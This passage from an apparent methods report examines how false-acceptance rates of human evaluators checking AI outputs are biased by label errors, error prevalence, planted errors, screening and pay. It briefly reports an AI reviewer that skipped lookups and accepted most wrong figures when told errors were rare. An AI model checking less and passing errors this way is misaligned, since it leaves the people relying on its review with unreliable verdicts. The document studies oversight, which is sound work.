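Let w be the true wrong-answer share, F the true false acceptance rate and C the correct acceptance rate. Suppose the gold labels mark a share e of the correct outputs as wrong, but never mark a wrong output as correct. The outputs labelled wrong then consist of w real errors and (1 − w) × e mislabelled correct outputs. Evaluators approve the real errors at rate F and the mislabelled outputs at rate C, so

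measured false acceptance = [w × F + (1 − w) × e × C] / [w + (1 − w) × e]

The same evaluators and labels can produce different measured acceptance rates, depending on how many outputs are wrong. Suppose evaluators approve 30% of wrong outputs (F) and 90% of correct ones (C), and 5% of correct outputs are mislabelled as wrong (e). If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 25 of the correct ones are mislabelled. On average, evaluators approve 150 of the real errors and 22.5 of the mislabelled outputs, so the measured rate is 172.5 / 525, or about 33%. If only 100 are wrong, 45 correct outputs are mislabelled. Evaluators then approve an average of 30 real errors and 40.5 mislabelled outputs, so the measured rate is 70.5 / 145, or about 49%.

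| Correct outputs labelled wrong (e) | Half of outputs wrong | A quarter wrong | A tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31% | 32% | 35% |
| 5% | 33% | 38% | 49% |
| 15% | 38% | 49% | 64% |

In every entry, the true rate at which people accept wrong outputs is 30%. Labels need to be more accurate when a model makes fewer errors, because at the same rate of mislabeling, correct outputs make up a larger share of those labeled wrong.

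A balanced set does not solve the problem if the researchers use the faulty labels to choose it. In the example where a tenth of the outputs are wrong, 45 of the 145 outputs labelled wrong, or 31%, are correct. If the researchers draw 50 outputs from that group and add 50 labelled correct, about 15 of the supposed errors will be correct answers. In the formula, w is the share of wrong outputs in the original pool, before any selection by label.

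The audits do not give a value for e, because a faulty problem does not necessarily mislabel every output. A strict test may reject some correct programs and pass others. But they suggest that 5% is not a pessimistic assumption for programming benchmarks. The best model at the time of the SWE-bench Verified audit failed about 95 of the 500 problems, and at least 82 of the 500 had serious faults. Models passed some of the faulty problems, but a study that took its "wrong" programs from such a model's failures would probably include many correct programs.

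The formula assumes that errors in the gold labels and evaluator errors are independent. This requires evaluators to approve mislabelled correct outputs as often as other correct outputs. This is plausible when a hidden test rejects a program because of a function name, since evaluators can't see what the test requires. It is less plausible when labellers reject a correct answer because it is oddly written, since evaluators may reject it for the same reason. If evaluators approved only half of the mislabelled outputs in the second example, the measured rate would be 36% instead of 49%.

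### How shared mistakes lower the rate

The opposite bias arises when gold labellers approve wrong answers for the same reasons as the evaluators. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong answers are convincing and 60 are clumsy. Evaluators accept 24 of the convincing answers and 6 of the clumsy ones, so the actual false acceptance rate is 30%. The gold labellers catch every clumsy answer but approve half of the convincing ones.

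The 20 convincing answers that the labellers approved count as correct. Of the 80 answers still labelled wrong, evaluators accept 12 convincing ones and 6 clumsy ones, so the measured rate is 18 / 80, or 22.5%. Evaluators also accept 12 of the 20 wrongly approved answers, but the study counts these as correct acceptances. If the labellers had approved all 40 convincing answers, the measured rate would have been 10%, and the study would have missed the errors that deceive people most.

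More generally, let G be the share of wrong outputs that the gold labellers approve, and B the share that both they and the evaluators approve. If no correct output is mislabelled,

measured false acceptance = (F − B) / (1 − G)

If the two groups make independent mistakes, B equals F × G and the measured rate is F. In the example, G is 20% and B is 12%, twice the 6% that independence would give. Adding labellers will not fix these shared mistakes if they all read the same persuasive argument. Giving labellers information or tools that the evaluators lack helps more, as does having them solve the problem before they see the model's answer. Wen and colleagues' reading labels had this advantage because people had answered the questions without reading the models' arguments.

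The two biases can occur in the same study and partly cancel out, so a plausible overall rate is not evidence that the labels are accurate.

### Rechecking the labels

Researchers often recheck only the cases where the gold label and the evaluator disagree. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for an automated judge of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into answering dangerous requests. Members of their team labelled 600 responses by whether the jailbreak had succeeded. Two people independently labelled a fifth of these and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

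The judge's verdicts differed from the labels on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled these without seeing the first label, the judge's verdict or the type of disagreement, and changed 18 labels. The share of successful jailbreaks that the judge missed, which corresponds to false acceptance, fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

The relabelling was blind, but the choice of cases almost guaranteed that the judge would look better. The table shows how measured false acceptance changes when reviewers overturn a label.

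| Verdict and original label | Result of overturning the label | Measured false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, labelled wrong (disagreement) | One accepted error fewer | Falls |
| Rejected, labelled correct (disagreement) | One rejected error more | Falls |
| Approved, labelled correct (agreement) | One accepted error more | Rises |
| Rejected, labelled wrong (agreement) | One rejected error fewer | Rises |

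Rechecking only the labels that the judge disagreed with can only lower its miss rate, because any corrections that would raise the rate are among the agreements. Timm and colleagues did not recheck the 516 agreements. If a recheck had overturned only 5% of those labels, compared with 21% of the disputed ones, the judge's miss rate would have been about 29%, slightly above the original figure. Selvam and Ghosh included agreements in their review. They found no missed errors in 31 answers that both the label and the judge had marked as sound, and one mistaken label among 23 that both had marked as wrong.

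A sound procedure therefore covers both groups:

1. Before labelling, write down what counts as wrong and test the definition on a few shared examples. Use the same definition for labellers and evaluators.
2. After the evaluators have finished, collect all the disagreements and a random sample of each kind of agreement. Record what share of each group the sample covers.
3. Shuffle the outputs and give them to new labellers, who see neither the original label nor the evaluators' verdicts, and don't know why each output is there.
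4. Let the labellers choose "correct", "wrong" or "ambiguous". Use the last category if the task supports two readings, or if specialists still disagree after comparing their reasons.
5. Scale up the corrections from the sampled agreements to the full groups, then recalculate the rate.

Suppose evaluators give one verdict on each of 1,000 outputs. They approve 140 of the 400 labelled wrong and 540 of the 600 labelled correct, so the measured false acceptance rate is 35%. The new labellers review all 200 outputs where the verdict and label disagree. They find that 28 of the 140 supposed false acceptances were correct outputs and that 6 of the 60 supposed false rejections were real errors. With these corrections alone, the rate falls to 112 / 378, or about 30%.

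The labellers also check a tenth of the agreements. They find three errors among 54 approved outputs labelled correct, and one correct output among 26 rejected outputs labelled wrong. Scaling these counts up by ten adds 30 accepted errors and removes 10 rejected ones, which brings the rate to 142 / 398, or about 36%.

Three errors in 54 is a small count, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1% to 15%. That uncertainty alone would put the final rate anywhere between about 32% and 43%. Sampling more heavily from the outputs that evaluators approved and that were labeled correct is usually worthwhile, because that group can contain many uncounted accepted errors.

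Researchers should publish the rate under the original labels, under the revised labels, and without the disputed outputs (those with an overturned label or an "ambiguous" verdict). The last figure should not replace the others, because the outputs that specialists argue about are probably also those that evaluators find hardest. Researchers can also calculate the rate twice, once counting all the ambiguous outputs as wrong and once counting them all as correct.

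## Choosing the outputs and the share that are wrong

After settling the gold labels, the experimenter has to choose which outputs to show people and how many of them should be wrong. Changing the share of wrong outputs changes false trust arithmetically, even if people judge each output the same way. It can also change how people judge, because they may set a different threshold for accepting an answer when errors are rare.

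### The arithmetic

Let w be the wrong-answer share, FA the false acceptance rate and CA the correct acceptance rate. Then

false trust = w × FA / [w × FA + (1 − w) × CA]

Suppose evaluators approve 50% of wrong outputs and 80% of correct ones. If 50% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, they approve 250 wrong outputs and 400 correct ones, so false trust is 250 / 650, or about 38%. If 5% are wrong, they approve 25 wrong outputs and 760 correct ones, so false trust is 25 / 785, or about 3%.

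| Wrong-answer share | Approval rate | False trust | Rejected outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 38% | 71% |
| 20% | 74% | 14% | 38% |
| 5% | 79% | 3% | 12% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.6% | 2% |

The false acceptance rate is 50% in every row. To convert false trust from one wrong-answer share to another, it is easier to work with odds:

odds that an approved output is wrong = [w / (1 − w)] × (FA / CA)

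In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, half the answers were wrong, and false trust was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had judged them the same way, false trust would have been about 4%. A figure for false trust therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the answers were wrong.

The last column of the table matters to anyone who has to act on rejections. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that look for fabricated citations, only about 16% of the flags raised by the best independent tool are right if 2% of citations are fabricated. By the odds formula, that tool is about nine times as likely to flag a fabricated citation as a genuine one, yet its user would look into about five false alarms for each fabrication it catches.

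Experimenters usually show people a much higher share of wrong outputs than users would meet, because it reduces the number of judgments they need. To estimate a false acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs about 96 independent judgments of wrong outputs. That takes 192 judgments in total if half the outputs are wrong, but 1,920 if 5% are. Using a balanced set, as Wen and colleagues did, would not make the estimate less accurate if people judged the same way whatever share of the outputs was wrong.

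### When targets are rare, people miss more of them

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in images and varied how often a target was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists have since found this prevalence effect in other tasks, including screening baggage, reading mammograms and spotting driving hazards.

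If the effect also occurs when people check AI answers, where a miss means accepting a wrong answer, the same evaluators would accept a larger share of a model's wrong answers when the model gives fewer of them.

The cause is mostly the threshold, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons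 that qualified.

Moving the threshold can be sensible. Suppose the earlier evaluators, with a d′ of 1, want to give as many correct verdicts as possible. If half the outputs are wrong, their best threshold is the midway one, at which they accept 31% of errors. If a fifth are wrong, their best threshold is more lenient, and they accept 81% of errors and 97% of correct outputs. They would then be right 81% of the time, compared with 69% at the midway threshold. An evaluator who is paid for accuracy and knows that errors are rare should therefore accept most of them, unless they are easy to spot.

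### The blood-cell experiments

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined how the prevalence effect changes labels that many people produce together. They began by reanalysing two experiments in which 96 undergraduates classified images of white blood cells as "blast" (cancerous) or "non-blast". Three specialists had supplied the gold labels. The share of blast cells varied between blocks of images, from 10% to 90%, and the students knew the share before each block. The students got feedback only during practice.

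As blast cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

Labelling companies often try to remove individual mistakes by taking a majority vote. Epping and colleagues drew seven judgments at random for each image and used the majority verdict. This lowered the error rates in almost every condition, but it raised the miss rate in the blocks with 10% blast cells. They explain the result with a simplified case in which every person has the same probability p of being right. A majority of three is right if all three people are right or if exactly two are:

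p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting this from p leaves p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive only if p is below one half. In that case, one person chosen at random does better than the majority of three, and larger groups do even worse.

At a miss rate of 51.1%, a majority vote does only slightly worse than a single verdict. In the simplified case, a majority of seven would miss about 52.4%. But a developer who uses seven verdicts pays for six extra on each output without catching more errors.

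Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small prizes. The 290 participants judged blood cells with no time limit. A third of the images were feedback items. Participants saw the correct answers to these afterwards, and only these items decided their place on the leaderboard. The other two thirds were the images that the platform supposedly wanted labelled, and 20% of these were always blast cells.

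The experiment varied the share of blast cells among the feedback items, which was either 20%, as in the other images, or 50%. It also varied how participants answered, either with yes or no or with a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

Every group judged the same main images, but the share of blasts among the feedback items changed the mistakes people made. When 20% of the feedback items were blasts, participants missed 35–40% of the blast cells in the main images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells, whichever way they answered. When 50% were blasts, participants missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so their mistakes were more evenly divided between the two kinds.

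It is hard to say which part of the feedback caused this. Raising the share of blasts among the feedback items to 50% also raised their share among all the images a participant saw, from 20% to 30%. It changed the best strategy for winning a prize too, since only the feedback items counted.

### Asking for probabilities and correcting them

The slider made little difference to individual verdicts, but it made a large difference when Epping and colleagues combined nine judgments for each image. With 20% blasts in the feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blast cells, while the averaged probabilities missed far fewer. A yes-or-no vote doesn't reflect how sure each person is. Suppose five people put the chance that a cell is a blast at 40% and four put it at 90%. They would vote five to four that it isn't a blast, but their average probability that it is one would be 62%.

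People's probabilities can still be too low across the board. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula that turns a stated probability p into a new one, f(p):

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%. The number α stretches or compresses the judgments around that point, and β moves them all up or down. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a judgment of 40% becomes 64%. The feedback items have known answers, so the researchers could use them to find the best-fitting values of α and β.

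Epping and colleagues first fitted the formula to each participant separately. When 20% of the feedback items were blasts, the individual miss rate rose to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. They attributed the rise in misses to the small number of feedback items per person and a tendency to overcorrect when targets are rare. But some of the rise follows from good calibration itself. A person who is only moderately good at recognising a rare kind of cell should seldom be more than 50% sure of having found one, and every blast cell rated below 50% counts as a miss.

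Averaging nine of these corrected judgments did not help much. Among images with an average probability between 29% and 43%, about three quarters were blast cells. The researchers applied the formula a second time, to the averages, which raised many of them above 50%. The miss rate dropped to about 9%, and false alarms stayed at about 3%. The researchers did not apply the formula to averages of the raw probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether correcting the individual judgments first was necessary.

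Finally, they trained image classifiers on the different sets of labels. The classifiers mostly reproduced the pattern of mistakes in their labels, though some missed slightly fewer cases. For example, the yes-or-no labels missed 28%, and a classifier trained on them missed 24%. The classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels they had learned from.

Epping and colleagues recommend that companies keep two sets of items with known answers: one with the natural share of targets, to measure performance, and another with whatever share produces the best judgments, to give feedback. This advice would also suit a study of false acceptance, but their evidence comes from small images that people take in at a glance. No published experiment appears to have varied the share of wrong answers in AI-written text or code and measured how people's verdicts changed.

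The effect could be larger for text and code than for cells, because an evaluator of text or code who expects few errors can stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer received 40 short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in the companies' filings. Twelve of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught all 12 when the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, but accepted 9 of them when the prompt put the rate at 3%, a false acceptance rate of 75%. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed rate as unverified reduced the number accepted only to 7.

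Every review that looked up the line exposing an error corrected the figure, so the accepted errors all came from reviews that had not looked it up. Discrimination between right and wrong figures therefore collapsed in this case because the reviewer did not check, whereas in visual search the threshold moves. The prompt had also set a price on each lookup and each missed error, which made a full check worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. The reviewer was largely following that calculation. People with a deadline face a similar trade-off, but without stated prices.

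### When rare errors make people stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. They did the same with threatening faces and unethical research proposals, widening each category to include milder cases as clear ones became rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. Evaluators who behaved this way would start to reject slightly imprecise answers as a model improved. Their false acceptance rate would fall, but they would reject more correct answers.

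Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, review the conditions under which researchers have found each effect. Three things seem to matter: whether people learn after each item if they were right, whether they know how common the targets are, and how clearly targets are defined. Their review and the results that Caruso and colleagues collected suggest the following expectations.

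| Situation | Expected effect | False acceptance when errors become rare |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each item | Strong prevalence effect | Rises |
| No feedback, but people know that errors are rare | Prevalence effect | Rises |
| No feedback, share unknown, clear definition | Weaker prevalence effect | Rises somewhat |
| No feedback, share unknown, partly clear definition | Inconsistent | Little change |
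| No feedback, share unknown, vague definition | Concept change | Falls |

The fourth row includes an experiment in which Lyu and colleagues showed blood cells to 25 novices and 21 people who worked in medicine, mostly laboratory technologists. Partway through, they reduced the share of blast cells from 50% to 20% without telling the participants. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting a blast changed reliably.

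Feedback is rare outside the laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that if anyone knew the right answer for each document, no human screener would be needed. The same is true of people who check AI answers. A study without feedback is therefore closer to ordinary use. In such a study, what evaluators believe about the error rate probably matters more than the actual rate. If the instructions say that half the answers are wrong, evaluators have reason to be stricter than they would be at work.

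Those beliefs can come from earlier in the session. After a block with feedback and few blast cells, novices stayed reluctant to report blasts in the next block, even though the feedback had stopped and half the cells were now blasts. *How one block of trials influences the next* found the same carry-over in a large online study with images of skin lesions. A practice round with feedback could therefore set participants' threshold for the whole session. This is a reason to give the practice round the same share of errors as the main task and to publish that share.

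Participants' beliefs can also come from outside the study. The professionals who started without feedback were already reluctant to report blast cells, and Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because they had rarely seen such cells in years of work. Someone who uses a reliable chatbot every day may likewise expect few errors when starting a balanced study.

### Natural and planted errors

When researchers plant errors, they know which answers are wrong, but the acceptance rate they measure applies to a model's natural errors only if the two kinds are equally hard to catch. The evidence on whether they are is mixed.

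*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) directly compares planted errors with natural ones, though it uses automated checks instead of people. The system turns a question into a database query and writes an answer from the result, and a set of checks then decides whether to withhold the answer. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. Simple rule-based checks withheld every planted error of the kind they were built to find, and checks by a language model withheld 70–90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

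The system also withheld between a third and two fifths of the unaltered correct answers, so even the 43.7% looks weak. A likely reason for the gap is that the planted errors came from the same checklist as the checks, while natural errors may not be on any list. People could show a similar gap if their instructions describe the types of error that the experimenter planted.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found the reverse with programs. They were building a model at OpenAI to point out faults in code, and tested it on two sets of bugs. Paid programmers created one set by inserting subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The other set came from OpenAI's ordinary rating work, where a rater had given ChatGPT's code a low score and described a clear fault. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

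Both the inserted and the natural bugs had been filtered. The programmers who inserted bugs had access to an AI critic and were asked to make sure that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues did not enforce this strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also point out that a person had already caught each natural bug, so that set left out every bug that raters had overlooked. The critic models found hundreds of overlooked errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

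A false acceptance rate measured on the natural bugs would therefore be too low, because the set leaves out the errors that people accept. A rate measured on the inserted bugs could be too high. To get an unbiased sample of natural errors, researchers need gold labels that don't depend on a reviewer noticing the error, such as labels from tests or an answer key. They then need to sample at random from all the outputs labeled wrong.

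Planting errors is still useful because natural errors of a particular kind may be too rare to study, and because a planted error can be compared with the same output before the change. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell edited code from unedited code, to check whether their edits had left obvious traces. Small models struggled to do so. If a simple classifier can pick out the altered outputs in a study, evaluators may be able to as well, without understanding the error.

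### The mix of easy and subtle errors

A false acceptance rate is an average over the errors in the set, so it depends on which errors are included. Suppose evaluators accept 10% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. The same evaluators, with the same thresholds, would have an overall rate of 22% if a fifth of the errors were subtle and 58% if four fifths were.

The share of errors people catch can vary widely by type of error. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of one type of planted error and 40% of the other, so their overall rate of 44% depended on how many of each the researchers had planted. Lijo's AI reviewer caught 89% of wrong figures copied from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44–67% of the other types of error.

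Some types of error may be missing from a set. For example, an experimenter who only inserts false statements would leave out omissions, which may be the hardest errors to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the other seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People might do better, but they too have nothing on the page to make them suspicious.

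*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) makes its mix of errors explicit by planting four types of error in scientific papers at three levels of severity (subtle, clear and blatant). It spreads the 12 combinations over three copies of each paper so that no copy contains an implausible number of errors. A study of people with this design could publish a separate rate for each combination, which readers could reweight to match another mix. The levels are comparable only within a type, because a subtle mathematical error may be harder to find than a subtle citation error.

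Some researchers choose persuasive errors, as Wen and colleagues did when they kept the most popular wrong option for each reading question. This suits a study of the worst case, but the resulting rate doesn't apply to a model's errors in general. Using the same verdicts to choose the errors and to measure the false acceptance rate can also inflate that rate. Suppose every wrong answer in a pool would fool 40% of people. Five people judge each answer, and the experimenter keeps those that fooled at least four. About 9% of the answers qualify by luck, and their apparent false acceptance rate is 82%, but a new group of evaluators would accept only 40% of them. Lijo describes the same problem in claims about which tasks an AI system handles reliably. In both cases, the remedy is to use separate sets of verdicts for choosing and measuring.

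When two models are compared, the better one tends to make fewer errors that are easy to spot, so a larger share of its errors is hard to spot. Its false acceptance rate can then be higher even if it is no more persuasive. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that both models got wrong. To illustrate this restriction, suppose an old model gets 50 questions wrong and a new one gets 30 of the same 50 wrong. Evaluators accept 20% of the errors that are easy to spot and 60% of those that are hard to spot, whichever model made them.

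| Errors counted | Easy to check | Hard to check | Accepted | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the old model's | 20 | 30 | 22 | 44% |
| All of the new model's | 5 | 25 | 16 | 53% |
| Questions both got wrong, either model | 5 | 25 | 16 | 53% |

On the shared questions, people accept 53% of both models' errors, which correctly shows no change in how convincing the models' arguments are. Comparing all the errors would wrongly suggest that the new model's arguments are more convincing, since the rate rises from 44% to 53%. But the shared questions overstate how often people accept the old model's errors, which is only 44% overall. Shared questions are therefore suited to comparing how convincing two models' arguments are, while a random sample of each model's errors is needed to measure how often people accept them. Although the new model's overall rate is higher, people accept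 fewer of its wrong answers, 16 compared with 22 for the old model.

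## Recruiting, instructing and paying evaluators

Two studies that show people the same outputs can measure different false acceptance rates if they recruit different people, or instruct or pay them differently. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied several of these conditions in one experiment. They asked 2,784 US residents, recruited through Prolific, to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions.

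Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the wrong values themselves, imitating mistakes that a language model had made with such tables. Experts provided the gold labels.

Beck and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of eight groups, which combined three conditions:

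- The values for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants who rejected a value either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Participants either did or didn't have the chance to win a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%. Everyone earned £1.95 for the task itself.

The performance figures for these conditions cover only the last seven tables. Four of them came with a wrong value and three with a correct one. Beck and colleagues call the false acceptance rate "undercorrection".

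### Crowd workers, students and experts

Experts should accept fewer wrong outputs than crowd workers when spotting the error takes specialist knowledge. The emissions experiment supports this indirectly. Participants accepted 18% of the values with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits, about 23% of those copied from the wrong year or category, and 69% of those that broke the reporting rules. The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but applying them took some understanding of emissions accounting.

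The same lack of knowledge also led participants to reject correct answers. One table came with a correct value, but participants needed to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this. Only 21% of them got it right.

Beck and colleagues tested only crowd workers. Experts would probably have caught many more of the rule violations and about as many of the confused digits, but this is a guess, because no study seems to have directly compared crowd workers, students and experts on the same wrong AI outputs. Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. The experts in *EduPanel* missed over half of the planted errors, and the medical professionals in the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues were reluctant from the start to report cancerous cells. Students fall somewhere between crowd workers and experts, and researchers often choose them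 for tasks such as programming, where crowd workers know too little and professionals cost too much.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) found that crowd workers in India did worse than those in the US on a content analysis task, however the researchers paid them.

In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The half with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong values. They also rejected more correct values, but were still more accurate overall. The link between favourable attitudes and false acceptance remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. This correlation may not be causal, since people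 who distrust AI may differ from others in ways the survey didn't cover.

The other 1,554 participants came from Prolific without taking the survey. They accepted wrong values about as often as the survey participants who were more favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues point out that a typical study would recruit people this way. Such a study may therefore find a higher false acceptance rate than one with a representative sample. A short attitude survey costs little (Beck and colleagues paid £0.75 for theirs) and lets readers compare samples. The researchers also warn that people who develop AI probably like it more than most, and so may miss more errors when they evaluate their own systems.

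### Screening and training

Many researchers remove evaluators who agree too readily, as Wen and colleagues did after their practice round. This lowers the measured rate even if it has no effect on how anyone judges. Take an invented example with 45 evaluators, of whom 10 accept 90% of wrong outputs and 35 accept 45%. The false acceptance rate of the whole group is

(10 × 90% + 35 × 45%) / 45 = 55%

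If the experimenter removes the ten, the rate falls to 45%.

A practice round would rarely identify all ten. Suppose it contains five wrong outputs, and the experimenter removes anyone who accepts all five. On average, this removes about six of the ten credulous evaluators (0.9⁵ is 59%) and fewer than one of the other 35 (0.45⁵ is 2%). The acceptance rate then falls to about 50%. Two studies that both "screened for quality" can therefore differ by several points, depending on the length and strictness of their practice rounds.

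A company that screens its raters the same way as the experiment needs the acceptance rate among screened participants. The rate among all participants is closer to how often ordinary users would accept wrong answers. To report both rates, the experimenter has to let everyone do the main task and exclude people only in the analysis.

Screening evaluators by overall accuracy can also raise the false acceptance rate. If half of the practice outputs are wrong, an evaluator who rejects everything scores 50%, the same as one who approves everything. Removing people who reject everything raises the rate among those who remain.

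Screening evaluators on practice items is safer than screening them on their verdicts in the main task. As with choosing outputs, using the same verdicts to select and to measure distorts the rate, here downwards. Beck and colleagues screened on main-task verdicts only as a check, repeating their analysis of the first three tables without the participants who had given the same verdict on all ten. The main findings did not change, which is reassuring for a comparison between groups, but the rate itself may still depend on who remains.

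Training should lower false acceptance by helping evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, especially if it covers the types of error in the main task. Its effect can change as people gain experience. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people from Prolific check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models, in some conditions with help from an AI fact-checker. At first, seeing search results and quotations without a verdict made the raters more accurate on sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. As the raters improved with practice, this help stopped making a difference, and help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A false acceptance rate measured on newcomers may therefore not apply to the same people once they have practised, particularly if they work with an AI assistant.

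### What evaluators expect to find

Evaluators who expect many errors should check more carefully and accept fewer wrong answers. Beck and colleagues tried to create this expectation with the first three of ten tables. They predicted that participants who started with three wrong values would trust the AI less afterwards than those who started with three correct ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully on the remaining seven tables.

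This is compatible with the blood-cell experiments, in which the share of cancerous cells in one block affected how people judged the next. Participants there learned after each image whether they were right. In the emissions task, the participants who started with three wrong values could discover that the AI was unreliable only by catching its mistakes themselves. All participants in that task had also worked through one correct and one incorrect example in the tutorial, so they knew both occurred.

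Telling evaluators the error rate might have a stronger effect. The AI reviewer that Lijo tested accepted far more errors when it was told that errors were rare, but people might react differently.

Small differences in wording can also change how hard people look for errors. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) planted 20 spelling errors in an article of 500 to 700 words and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk \$0.50 to find them. One group could earn \$1 extra by finding at least 5 errors, and another by finding at least 25% of the errors that other workers had found. The two targets were about equally hard, since a quarter of 20 is 5, but the second group found 1.9 more errors on average. The first group hadn't stopped reading earlier, so Ho and colleagues suspect that the second group thought they needed more than five because they didn't know how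 many errors there were.

In another experiment, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single error would secure their pay. These workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers who had received no such promise. The researchers conclude that workers usually fear that a client will refuse to pay for careless work. Promising to pay everyone regardless of performance is fair to participants, but it may also lead them to accept more wrong answers.

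### When a rejection takes extra work

Evaluators may approve a doubtful output because rejecting it would mean more work. In the emissions experiment, participants who had to supply the right value after each rejection rejected fewer values. *Bias in the Loop* emphasises in its abstract that they accepted more wrong values, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%, p = 0.028).

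The accuracy figures show how large the second effect must have been. Four of the seven values were wrong, so

accuracy = [4 × (1 − false acceptance) + 3 × correct acceptance] / 7

Accuracy rose by 2 points even though false acceptance also rose, so correct acceptance must have risen by at least about 5 points. If false acceptance rose by 3 points, for example, correct acceptance must have risen by about 9. The extra work therefore mainly made people more willing to approve values, and there is no sign that it made them worse at telling right values from wrong ones. In a regression controlling for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappears, but the drop in rejections remains.

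Saving effort may not be the whole explanation. A participant who wrongly rejects a correct value has to look for a better one, and may change the verdict after failing to find one. This would reduce false rejections, but it can't explain why people accepted more errors.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejected, so that both verdicts take the same effort. Unequal effort is also a concern in any study that asks for a written reason only after a rejection. Asking for a reason after every verdict would avoid the problem but make the session longer.

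### Paying for accuracy

In the emissions experiment, a bonus for correct verdicts had no consistent effect, although it should lower false acceptance by making a careful check worth the effort. Participants who could win the bonus rejected slightly more values, both right and wrong, but were no more accurate. Shaw and colleagues had also found that most of their payment schemes made little difference, but bonuses improved the work in some of Ho and colleagues' experiments.

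Two further experiments tested how pay affects people who receive AI advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), 114 people solved difficult mazes with an AI that suggested which exit to take. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI's suggestions. The table compares the payments and results.

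| Experiment | Task | Extra pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | Content analysis | \$0.03 on a base of \$0.30 | Mostly weak effects |
| Ho and colleagues | Finding planted spelling errors | \$1 on a base of \$0.50 | 1.3 more of 20 errors found |
| Ho and colleagues | Spotting differences between images | \$1 on a base of \$0.50 | More correct answers |
| Ho and colleagues | Transcribing accented speech | \$1 on a base of \$0.50 | No clear effect |
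| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Mazes with AI suggestions | \$0.50 per correct maze instead of \$0.01 | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
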